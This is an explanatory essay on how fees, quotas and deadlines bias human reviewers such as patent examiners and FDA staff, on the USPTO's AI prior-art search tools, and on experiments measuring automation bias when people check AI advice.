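The patent office depends on the fees that applicants pay, although examiners don't receive them. *Promoting the Useful Arts*, Wasserman's (2019) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that examining an application cost the office about $4,200 in fiscal year 2016, while a large company paid $1,600 for the examination. The office therefore lost about $2,600 when it refused a large company's application. If it granted the patent, the company paid another $1,510 immediately and up to $12,600 in renewal fees over the patent's full term. Small businesses paid half as much.

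Frakes and Wasserman studied whether this arrangement affects decisions. Fees covered about half of the office's costs until 1991, when Congress raised them by about 70 percent and made the office rely almost entirely on fee income. The researchers used the office's yearly figures for 1983 to 2010 and sorted patents into 37 technology groups. The share of owners who paid the first renewal fee ranged from about 70 percent in the lowest group to 93 percent in the highest, so a grant was worth more to the office in some fields than in others.

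The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. A simple comparison of the years before and after 1991 would prove little, because grant rates change for many reasons, such as better or worse applications. Suppose the grant rate rose from 70 to 74 percent in fields with high renewal rates and fell from 70 to 68 percent in fields with low ones. If both rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the rate in high-renewal fields would also have fallen to 68 percent, so the estimated effect of the fees is 6 percentage points. The study compared large companies with applicants who paid half fees in the same way.

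After 1991 the office favoured large companies and fields where owners usually renew their patents. It favoured them more when it was short of money, which Frakes and Wasserman judged by comparing the income from existing patents with the cost of clearing the backlog. They conclude that the office granted more of the lucrative patents when it struggled to cover its costs, but was not trying to collect as much as it could.

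The comparison between fields may partly reflect changes unrelated to fees. Fields with high renewal rates included semiconductors and genetics, which were changing quickly in the 1990s. Their grant rates could have risen anyway if applications improved or examiners came to understand them better. The link with the office's finances is harder to explain this way, because a steady improvement in one field would not follow the year-to-year changes in how tight money was.

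Nobody knows exactly how a shortage of money would affect examiners' decisions. Managers might encourage examiners to grant patents in particular fields. Examiners might also respond on their own, for example because the office cuts overtime when income falls. In either case, renewal fees would be slow to relieve the shortage, since the first one is paid three and a half years after the grant.

A related 2015 study looked at costs instead of income. In the United States, a rejected applicant can always file again, and repeat filings made up about 40 percent of applications in 2016, up from 11 percent in 1980. Granting a patent prevents many of these filings. Wasserman told the senators that, when backlogs grew, the patent office had raised its grant rate more in technologies where applicants tend to refile.

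In *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman proposed that the office charge the full cost of examination at the start and drop the fee for issuing a patent. The office would then earn the same whether it granted or refused a patent, at least until renewal fees came due. A company that pays a contractor to check AI output could apply the same principle by paying for each item the contractor examines, whether or not it passes.

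### Do other reviewers behave the same way?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new medicines may be sold. Since 1992 it has collected fees from applicants, but it earns nothing extra for an approval. In return for the fees, it agreed to decide most applications by a deadline, which was at first six months for priority drugs and twelve months for others.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks before these deadlines. They also compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal on safety grounds. Withdrawals are rare, so this estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The same drugs had 4.4 times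 the odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious kind.

FDA staff challenged the data and the conclusion in the same journal later that year. Carpenter and his colleagues stood by the link between deadlines and safety problems but corrected their data, so the original ratios are a poor guide to the strength of that link. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which Carpenter published with other colleagues in 2012, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

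A difficult drug may take longer to review and also be more likely to cause problems later, even if nobody rushes. The comparison group partly answers this objection because it includes drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, which should be among the hardest cases. A more basic limit is that the studies follow only approved drugs. Even if they show that deadlines led reviewers to miss dangers, they cannot show whether deadlines also led the FDA to reject good drugs.

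Food inspectors have no such deadline for each case, but they do have a usual time for going home. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors cited about 4 percent fewer violations for each hour they had already spent on inspections that day, and about 5 percent fewer when the visit might run past the usual end of their working day. They also cited more violations after visiting a site with poor results.

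Tiredness could explain why inspectors cite fewer violations as their hours add up. It explains less well why citations drop further when an inspection might make the inspector finish late, which looks more like a wish to get home. The researchers could not check how many violations each kitchen had. Still, the easiest way for an inspector to finish early is to overlook problems, because that leaves less to write down and discuss with the owner.

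*Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the best-known study of this kind, but its findings are the least secure. It examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of requests granted was about 65 percent at the start of a session, fell almost to zero by the end, and returned to about 65 percent after a meal break. The paper suggested that judges who are tired from making decisions default to refusing, which leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged.

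Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year, in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last before a break, and they won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those with one. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation.

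Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, about seven minutes compared with five. In *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016), Andreas Glöckner simulated what happens if judges avoid starting a case that looks long just before a break. Short cases, which are mostly refusals, then collect at the end of the session, even if no judge decides any case differently. He concluded that the original study had probably overstated the effect. The parole rulings are therefore weak evidence that tired reviewers become stricter.

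### Three pressures and the errors they cause

These studies involve three pressures, which often occur together. A reviewer may have too little time to examine the case, may want to be finished, or may earn more by handling more cases. Each can produce a different kind of error, depending on what the reviewer must do to approve or refuse.

When reviewers have too little time, their errors shift towards the default, which is the decision they must make if they find nothing to change it. A patent examiner must approve an application unless they find a fault, so a shorter search produces more misses. A disability benefits official may grant a benefit only after confirming that the applicant qualifies, so facts the official has no time to confirm count against the applicant. When the careful reviewer in the first section's example cut the search short, misses doubled and false alarms stayed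 at 6, because approval was the default. If refusal were the default, the same haste might leave misses at 8 and raise false alarms to 18.

Reviewers who want to finish tend towards whichever decision closes the case soonest, which need not be the default. At the patent office before 2011, the quickest choice on the last day of the fortnight was a flimsy rejection, although the law favours granting. In parole hearings, refusal seems to be both the default and the quicker decision, so a judge in a hurry would tend to keep people in prison who should go free. For new drugs, refusal is the legal default because the company must prove its case, yet the evidence points to risky approvals. This may be because an approval ends the FDA's argument with the company, while a refusal often starts another round. When refusing takes more work than approving, a reviewer who wants to finish will tend to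 miss faults, even where the law puts the burden of proof on the applicant.

Rewarding reviewers for volume encourages them to choose whichever decision earns the most credit per hour, which is the quicker one if approvals and refusals earn the same. If a refused applicant comes back and the second review earns fresh credit, the reviewer has a reason to refuse sound work. Where the second review earns little, as with rewritten patent claims, the reviewer has a reason to approve the work the first time. Changing the default decision would not remove these incentives. An organisation that earns more from approvals, as the patent office does, also has an incentive to approve flawed work, whichever decision is the default.

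More hours per case should help a reviewer who has too little time, but may do nothing for one who leaves the work until the deadline. The 2011 reform ended the last-day rejections but kept the quota, which suggests that the rejections came more from how examiners spread their work than from how much time they had.

The wish to finish could lead people who check AI output to approve bad work or send back good work. Approving takes one click, but so does sending the work back with a vague request to improve it, and the AI may return a new version within a minute. A reviewer near the end of a shift might prefer to send work back if a colleague will check the next version, but approve it if they would have to check the next version themselves for no credit.

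## Have AI search tools made patent examination better?

Examiners spend about 40 percent of their time searching for prior art, so a better search tool could make up for some of the hours they lack. The US patent office believes its AI tools do this, but GAO found that by April 2025 the office had not assessed whether they led examiners to more appropriate prior art. In October 2025, the office made one of the tools, Similarity Search, a compulsory part of examination.

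### How Similarity Search works

In a conventional search, the examiner chooses the words and classification codes to look for. For Oetiker's hose clamp, an examiner might search for every document that mentions both "clamp" and "hook". Similarity Search instead starts from the application. According to *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (Hanlon, 2025), a memo that amends the examiners' manual, the examiner selects material from the application, including the specification and claims, and AI models return a list of US and foreign patent documents that resemble it. The USPTO says that the tool ranks the results and that the examiner can easily run the search again when the applicant rewrites the claims.

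The examiner can also emphasise particular classification codes, paragraphs, sentences or words. If most of an application describes the ordinary parts of a hose clamp, an unadjusted search will probably return ordinary hose clamps. Emphasising the sentences about the hook should bring up more documents with hooks, but the examiner must first realise that the hook is the important part.

The adjustment matters because a document can closely resemble an application without being a reason to reject it. Suppose a claim combines a metal band, a tightening screw, a hook and a spring release, and the top ten results all describe the first three features but not the release. To reject the claim, the examiner would need another document that describes the release. That document may be about a different product and share little text with the application, so a ranking by overall resemblance would tend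 to place it low.

Similarity Search returns only patent documents. Scientific articles also count as prior art, and examiners have to look for those by other means.

### From an option to a requirement

Examiners began using Similarity Search in September 2022. The USPTO then described it as an addition to other search tools and let examiners decide whether to apply the results. Hanlon's memo of 24 October 2025 made the search mandatory, effective immediately, for utility patents, which cover how things work, and plant patents, which cover new plant varieties.

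Examiners must also record the query and every document it returned in the application file, and a note that they used the tool is not enough. But Hanlon does not say how many of the results an examiner must read, or whether the AI search should come before or after the examiner's own. The memo does not mention any extra time for the new step. An examiner could apparently comply by running the query and saving the list, and the file might not show whether anyone had opened the documents.

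In September, *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* (Will, 2026) reported that the office was considering more tools for searching and drafting. A month later, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reported a plan to give examiners AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said that agents could shorten the review process to one year, "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations." His forecast doesn't address how agents would affect accuracy. If agents draft office actions as well as search, examiners will also become reviewers of AI output in the usual sense, approving or correcting decisions that AI has written.

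### Sending the results to applicants first

In October 2025 the office also began a pilot that gave applicants AI search results before an examiner started work. According to USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), an applicant petitioned to take part when filing the application. If the office agreed, an internal AI tool searched US and foreign patent documents, and the office sent the applicant a list of up to ten, ranked by relevance. The applicant could ignore the list, narrow the claims, postpone the examination, or abandon the application and recover some of the fees.

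The pilot could reduce the number of broad claims that applicants rewrite heavily after the first office action. An applicant who sees the list of prior art at the start may narrow the claims before that action, so the examiner's first review, which gets the most time, covers the claims that matter. The same list could help an applicant reword a claim to look less like the documents found without making it more inventive.

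The USPTO trained the tool's models on public patent data, including patent text, classifications, people's ratings of how similar documents are, and citations between documents. The citations record connections that examiners and applicants have already made. A model can learn a great deal from them, but it may also reproduce their gaps. If examiners have rarely cited clothing patents against hose clamps, the data contain few examples of that connection.

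Few applicants joined the pilot. The office first wanted at least 1,600 applications, then doubled the target to 3,200 and dropped the petition fee. By 16 April 2026 it had received 169 petitions and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). The office extended the deadline to 1 June and has since closed the pilot. Applicants may have been reluctant to have a list of damaging documents added to a file that the public can later read.

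The pilot's web page, USPTO's *Automated Search Pilot Program*, gives no results. Even good results from a group of 76 would be weak evidence about decisions. If 68 percent ended in a grant, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, too large to detect a moderate effect. The participants also volunteered, so they probably differ from other applicants. The evaluation plan mentions the list's usefulness to applicants, their feedback and whether the office could send such lists on a larger scale. It does not mention counting the faults examiners catch with and without the list, although better examination was one of the pilot's stated aims.

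The most detailed account of a participant's experience comes from an anonymous patent attorney who commented on IPWatchdog's article. The attorney considered three of the ten documents on the client's list slightly relevant and the other seven useless. This is one anonymous complaint about one application, so it cannot show how well the tool usually works.

### What the office has measured

According to the office's usage data, examiners had run more than 1.3 million AI-powered queries by September 2023, or about 145 for each examiner it employed a year later. Examiners may have run that many because the tools were useful, or because they got poor lists of results and had to change the search's emphasis and try several more times.

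In the office's surveys from fiscal year 2023, examiners said the AI tools made their work take longer and were not yet useful. In a survey the following year, 46 percent were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with their tools for searching prior art. That figure covers all the search tools, not only those with AI, and examiners in GAO's focus groups complained as much about crashes and broken buttons as about poor results.

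A tool that adds an hour of reading can still be worthwhile if the examiner finds a document that defeats the application, although the examiner has to make up the hour somewhere. The surveys cannot distinguish that hour from one wasted on irrelevant documents. They also predate the mandate by at least a year, and the tools may have improved since then. *AI to Power Major US Patent System Overhaul, Says USPTO Chief* reports that the office's director, John Squires, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that new systems find prior art faster, but it gives no data for this claim. Faster searches would also not show that examiners find better documents.

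The way the office introduced Similarity Search makes its effect hard to measure. While the tool was optional, the examiners who chose to use it may have been unusually diligent or unusually short of time. In October 2025, the office required all examiners to use it and also raised quotas, so either the tool or the quotas could explain any later change in grant rates.

Comparing examiners could partly solve this. The office could use its records to separate examiners who already ran Similarity Search on most cases before the mandate from those who rarely did. The higher quotas applied to both groups, but the mandate changed the working habits of only the second. If only the second group then began to cite stronger prior art, the tool would be a plausible reason. The comparison would still assume that both groups cope equally well with higher quotas.

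### When the wording hides the prior art

Similarity Search takes its query from text the applicant wrote, and some applicants would rather the examiner did not find the closest documents. Patent law lets applicants define their own terms, so a clamp maker could call the hook a "self-disengaging retention element" and never use the word "hook".

In *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) ran an experiment in which people with and without knowledge of the technical field used a machine-learning search tool to examine patent applications whose wording hid relevant prior art. The tool favoured documents whose text resembled the claims, and finding the most relevant documents took knowledge of the field. The researchers' analysis of observational data on patent examination supported the same conclusion.

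They call the cause "input incompleteness", meaning that the application lacks the words that would lead to the right document. The results would be skewed even if the training data, the usual concern in discussions of machine learning bias, were faultless. Someone who knows the field can supply the missing words. An examiner who has worked on clamps for years would recognise the "retention element" as a hook and search for hooks, while a newcomer would have only the list to work from.

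The experiment is good evidence that a search tool cannot fully replace knowledge of the field, but weak evidence of how much that knowledge matters at the office today. The participants' tool predates Similarity Search, and newer language models are much better at recognising when different phrases mean the same thing. They might well match a "retention element" to a hook. The study also concentrated on applications with misleading wording, and expertise presumably matters less when applicants describe their inventions plainly.

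A better model would not completely solve the problem, because applicants can leave out facts as well as disguise them. For example, an applicant might never mention that the clamp's release works like the one on a ski boot. No model can match a missing description, although one with enough general knowledge might infer it. Applicants with access to a similar search tool can also rewrite a claim until the most damaging document drops down the list.

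The office cannot count on examiners to know an application's field, either. Examiners complain that the classification system often sends them cases outside their expertise. In a 2016 survey for GAO, 75 percent said they had encountered misclassified applications, and examiners in GAO's focus groups still reported the problem years later. Many examiners keep these cases because having them reassigned takes so much effort.

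Misclassification may also affect the AI search, because Similarity Search uses the classification codes as part of its query. If a contractor files a hose clamp under garments, the tool may favour documents about garments. The case may also go to an examiner who knows garments, who would depend more on a good list of results than a hose clamp specialist would and be less likely to notice that the list is poor.

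Long-serving examiners also know useful documents from past work. A patent lawyer writing in Mondaq's *USPTO's Automated Search Pilot Program* suspects that the AI may overlook these "go-to" references, because examiners found them through intuition and years of work, not through similar wording. This is a guess, and it may be partly wrong, because the models had a chance to learn from the training data which documents examiners often cited.

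### Searching before reading the list

The office's 2024 trial with applicants' reading lists offers a way to separate an examiner's own search from a list someone else supplied. One group of examiners searched for prior art before looking at the applicant's list. A second group read the list only after deciding the case, and about 93 percent of them kept their decision.

That share may understate how useful the lists were. Examiners who have just finished a decision may be reluctant to reopen it, especially if that means more work, so some may have given the late documents less weight than they deserved. The office could have checked this by showing the same documents to other examiners before they decided and comparing the decisions.

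The 7 percent who changed their decision presumably learned something that their own search had missed. Even if all 36 examiners in the unit had been in the second group, 7 percent would be two or three people, so the result gives only a rough idea of how often a list makes a difference.

The result does not carry over directly to Similarity Search, because the tool ranks documents by resemblance, while an applicant's list may be padded. The office could still run the same test on the AI tool. Examiners would finish their own search, write down a decision, and then open the tool's list. The office could then count how often the list changed a decision and assess whether the new decision was better. This would measure what the tool adds, which GAO found had not been done.

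### Does the list add to the search or replace it?

The value of a ranked list depends on what the examiner stops doing after receiving it. Suppose 40 of 100 applications should be rejected, each because of one earlier document. The examiner's own search finds that document in 26 of the 40 cases, the AI list contains it in 28, and both find it in 20.

| Method | Decisive documents found (of 40) | Missed |
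|---|---|---|
| Examiner's own search | 26 | 14 |
| AI list alone | 28 | 12 |
| Both | 34 | 6 |

An examiner who does a full search without the AI tool's list misses 14 documents. Adding the list to that search reduces the misses to 6, while relying on the list alone leaves 12. The examiner's own search would have found 6 of those 12, so an office that compared only the totals of 14 and 12 might wrongly conclude that the tool had safely replaced the examiner's search.

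Using both searches helps when each finds documents that the other misses. If the tool found the same 26 documents as the examiner and 2 more, the examiner's full search would add nothing, and the tool could replace it without losing any documents. So the office would need to know how much the two searches overlap, as well as how many documents each one finds. A tool that learned from examiners' past citations may find many of the same documents they do, while a tool that compares whole texts may find documents that examiners' keywords would miss.

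Time limits push examiners to replace their own searches with the tool's list. An examiner who has 20 hours for an application and spends 40 percent of them searching has eight hours to search. Reading 20 documents from the list at six minutes each takes two of those hours. Unless the list saves as much time elsewhere, the examiner has two fewer hours for their own search, and rising quotas leave less time to spare. The office has said that the tool should not replace other searches, but that statement does not protect the time they need.

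### Documents that are not on the list

If an examiner finds no decisive document in the list, that is some evidence that none exists. In the example above, this happens for 72 applications. No decisive document exists for 60 of them, and the tool missed one for the other 12. The chance that such a document exists therefore falls from 40 percent to 17 percent. An examiner who takes the list as proof that the invention is new will be wrong in those 12 cases.

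A search that finds no decisive document is much weaker evidence that none exists if the applicant has disguised the invention. Suppose the tool would then find only 8 of the 40 documents. It would find nothing decisive for 92 applications, but 32 of those would still have a decisive document. The chance that one exists would therefore be 35 percent, only slightly below the 40 percent before the search. In both cases, the examiner sees a ranked list of documents that resemble the application, with no indication of how likely the tool was to find the decisive one.

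Omissions are therefore harder to catch than irrelevant results. An examiner can see within minutes that a document about garden hoses has nothing to do with the invention, and loses little time. But nothing on the list shows that a document is missing. The record that Hanlon's memo requires does not help the examiner notice the omission, because it includes only what the tool returned. It could help years later, if a court invalidates the patent and someone checks whether the decisive document was on the list, but few patents reach a court.

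Not every omission matters. If Similarity Search had existed when Oetiker applied, it might have left out the patent on clothes fasteners, but the court decided that the examiner should not have relied on that patent anyway. Judging whether an omission matters requires knowledge of both the technology and the law. An examiner who knows clamps might notice that an application avoids the word "hook" and search again under the ordinary term, while an examiner who doesn't know clamps would have no reason to doubt these search results more than any others.

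## How often do reviewers accept an AI's mistakes, and does time pressure make it worse?

The patent office's files show what an examiner decided after seeing an AI's list of documents, but not what the same examiner would have decided without it. Experiments can show both, because researchers ask people for a judgement before and after showing them an AI's advice. The researchers know the right answers and make some of the advice wrong, so they can count how often people abandon a right answer.

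### How researchers measure automation bias

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave 129 people a task like a border officer's comparison of a traveller with a passport photo. Participants looked at 78 pairs of faces and said whether each pair showed one person or two. They then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and answered again. The system was right about 72 of the 78 pairs, and the researchers told participants how accurate it was.

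The system's advice raised participants' accuracy from 65.3 percent to 78.9 percent. But in 138 cases, participants had the right answer and changed it after seeing a wrong verdict from the system. The measure counts only these cases, because a participant who was wrong both before and after seeing a wrong verdict may have made an ordinary mistake.

Whether 138 is a lot depends on the comparison:

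| Comparison | Number of judgements | Share abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 10,062 | 1.4% |
| Judgements followed by wrong advice | 774 | 18% |
| Right first answers followed by wrong advice | about 345 | about 40% |

The last row is an estimate based on the drop in accuracy after wrong advice. It best measures how easily wrong advice sways people, while the first row measures how much harm the advice did overall. Published rates use different comparisons, so 7 percent in one study and 40 percent in another may describe similar behaviour.

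Changing a right answer can be reasonable. A participant who is right 65 percent of the time, and knows that the system is right 92 percent of the time, would do best to always follow it. Doing so would lose all 345 right answers but still raise accuracy to 92.3 percent. Yet when participants were wrong and the system was right, they switched only about half the time. They trusted the system too little overall, but accepted its mistakes almost as often as its corrections. Their inability to tell when to trust it was a bigger problem than how much they trusted it.

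The method records when people adopt wrong advice, but it rarely records when they overlook faults that the machine did not flag, which is the other half of automation bias. Asking people to answer before they see the advice may also make them more attached to their answer, so the method could understate how often they would follow advice that came first.

### Seven percent of what?

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts do a routine task, estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. One common DNA test needs at least 25 percent, so an estimate counted as right if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true figure. The experts judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside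 them.

In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or 7 percent, an expert who had been right without the AI followed its wrong advice and gave a wrong estimate. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 percent. The share of right judgements that experts abandoned after wrong advice must be higher than 7 percent, because the 560 also include cases where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start.

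The AI also led experts from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times, compared with 38 times from right to wrong. Yet it brought their estimates closer to the truth on average, cutting the typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had no time limit. Both results are possible because an estimate can move closer to the true figure and still cross the cutoff into a wrong answer. If the true figure is 26 percent, an expert who moves from 30 to 24 gets closer to it but ends up on the wrong side of the cutoff.

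Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the AI. Experts' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells vary a good deal, and someone who answers 27 percent one week might answer 23 percent two weeks later even without advice. No group judged the images a second time without advice, so we can't tell how many of the changes the AI caused.

### Does a deadline make it worse?

For half the images, the pathologists had a ten-second countdown. They abandoned right answers for wrong ones equally often with and without it, 19 times in 280 estimates in each condition. But in those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This is weak evidence that time pressure makes the errors larger, because there were so few cases and the errors varied so much that the difference could be chance.

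The evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI is firmer. The researchers measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). An expert who first answers 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 40 percent scores 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that the AI's figure had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own, and more under time pressure.

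Hua and colleagues varied how long the faces stayed on the screen. Their results are similar:

| Viewing time | Answers changed after advice | Fall in accuracy after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 14.8% | 31.1% |
| 5 seconds | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| 2 seconds | 17.7% | 44.4% |

Participants changed more answers when they had less time, partly because their first answers were worse and so differed from the system's more often. As a result, the system helped them most when they had the least time. Under more time pressure, they also seemed to abandon more right answers after wrong advice, but that difference was not statistically significant. Each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed, too few to rule out a real effect. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, showed the same pattern, but the effects were not significant.

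The effect of time pressure may depend on when it occurs. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues that separated time to study the case from time to respond to the advice. Participants with less time to respond moved closer to the AI's advice, while those with more time to study the case first trusted themselves more. On spatial reasoning puzzles, however, people resisted the AI's advice even when hurried. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found only a marginal rise in over-reliance under time pressure when people received the advice after giving their own answers. Some older experiments even found that hurried people used automated advice less, perhaps because weighing advice also takes time.

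More time may make people less likely to follow an AI's advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) set no deadline but recorded how long people took to make diagnoses with an AI's help. When the stakes were low, slower participants rejected wrong advice more often but also accepted right advice less often. When the stakes were high, the study found no link between taking longer and rejecting wrong advice. People who already doubt the AI may take longer, so these results do not show that extra time caused people to reject its advice.

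Most of these tasks take seconds or minutes. *Offloading Score* (2026) came closer to ordinary work by giving people either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. But it was designed to check a new measure of reliance and assumed that the one-hour group would rely on AI more, so it is not an independent test of whether time pressure increases reliance. It was also small, with 20 people in each group.

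People in a hurry probably follow AI more, whether it is right or wrong. Reviewers follow an AI by approving its work, so time pressure should raise approvals, much as patent examiners with fewer hours granted more applications. The experiments provide weaker evidence that time pressure makes people miss more errors, mainly because the AI made so few errors in them.

### Checking an AI's figures

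In the studies of faces and tumour cells, people judged each case before they saw any advice, but reviewers of AI output usually start with the AI's answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tested this second arrangement by having 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Each participant checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which contained an error.

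Participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. They caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of figures that broke the reporting rules, which were shown on the screen. No group worked without the AI, so we can't tell how many of these misses came from trusting it. Many probably came from not understanding the rules. In one case, participants would have been right to simply trust the AI, but only 21 percent accepted its figure, because seeing why it was correct required specialist knowledge.

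Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error. They flagged fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for the others, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues accounted for other factors. The extra work seems to have made participants less willing to flag a figure without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. Examiners who must write out every rejection face similar extra work. Overall accuracy did not suffer here, but being less willing to flag errors would be harmful wherever a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

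A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes another set of experiments, in which a 20-cent bonus combined with immediate feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20 to 42 percent. The feedback may have mattered more than the money, since people cannot correct a habit if they do not know it makes them less accurate.

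### Do people defer more because it is an AI?

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers defer to AI in particular or to any earlier opinion. Teachers saw the same student work with the same wrong mark, but some were told that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers in Greece took part. It also reports that in the harsh version of the exercise, the work deserved eight marks but had received five, and the teachers could see everything they needed to work this out.

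The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised mark remained from the correct one. When the original mark was too harsh, this gap was 22 percent larger for teachers who believed an AI had set the mark than for those who believed a colleague had. When the original mark was too generous, this belief made no detectable difference.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that people see an AI's strictness as a sign of competence but don't see its leniency that way. The teachers' answers fit this explanation. Their beliefs about the AI's ability and responsibility accounted for over half of the effect, assuming that nothing else influenced both their beliefs and their marks.

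Whether the AI's error is harsh or generous matters for oversight. A harsh mark resembles a false alarm, and a generous one resembles a miss. On this evidence, the AI label would be a bigger problem for someone checking benefit claims an AI has refused than for someone checking claims it has approved. But both reviewers could still accept the AI's decision too readily, as they might a colleague's.

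### The doctor, the AI and the pair

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but its help did not improve their average performance. Doctors who could tell good advice from bad should do at least as well with an AI as either would alone.

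The radiologists' estimates moved about 18 percent closer to the AI's predictions. They did better when the predictions strongly indicated that a disease was absent and worse when the predictions were uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The first is giving the AI too little weight. In simplified form, their model is:

log odds after advice = b × AI's evidence + d × radiologist's own log odds

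Someone who combined the AI's evidence with their own correctly would give each a weight of 1 (b = d = 1), as long as the AI's evidence counts only what it adds to their own. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence (b) and 0.88 for their own (d). Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 20 percent, and the AI adds new evidence that is four times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. The radiologist's estimate should rise to 50 percent, but with these weights it rises only to about 30 percent.

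The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so a harmless shadow may raise both their estimates of the chance of disease. The radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence. When the AI put the chance of disease between 20 and 60 percent, they raised their own estimates on average, although correctly combining the two estimates would have lowered them. This explains how people who give an AI too little weight can still accept its mistakes.

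The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. That advice might change with practice. The participants had seen only 50 examples of the AI's output before they began, and the researchers' model suggests that radiologists who combined the evidence correctly would benefit considerably from the AI.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists in a working hospital system, who read more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs over two years. They agreed with the AI 84 percent of the time when it reported a clot and 97 percent of the time when it did not. They rejected reported clots less often as the two years went on. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI reported, while others accepted almost all of them.

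Agreement rates don't show who was right. Most such scans show no clot, and two careful readers working separately would also agree on most of those. The wide variation in agreement rates between radiologists is more informative. Unless their patients or scans differed greatly, some radiologists must have accepted or rejected too many of the AI's reports.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that research on automation bias neglects the problem of people overruling an AI that is right. In the face-matching study, participants reached 79 percent accuracy with the system's help, while the system alone reached 92 percent. Most of that gap came from participants rejecting correct advice.

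### Who gives way most often?

Less experienced people are usually more vulnerable to wrong advice. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
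| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study cannot show how many the radiologists would have rated correctly without one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions much better than less experienced ones.

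Other studies found smaller differences. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), trained tutors gave wrong answers to 66 percent of the questions an AI had mislabelled, and members of the public to 75.5 percent. People who saw no AI labels did better on those questions. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that people with more experience, and people with more confidence in their own unaided judgement, relied less on the AI.

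Beginners also have the most to gain from AI help. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a paper on collapsed lungs, cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI. This may explain why Agarwal and colleagues report that experience does not reliably predict who benefits from it. If beginners gain more from correct advice and lose more from wrong advice, their overall gain may not differ much from an expert's.

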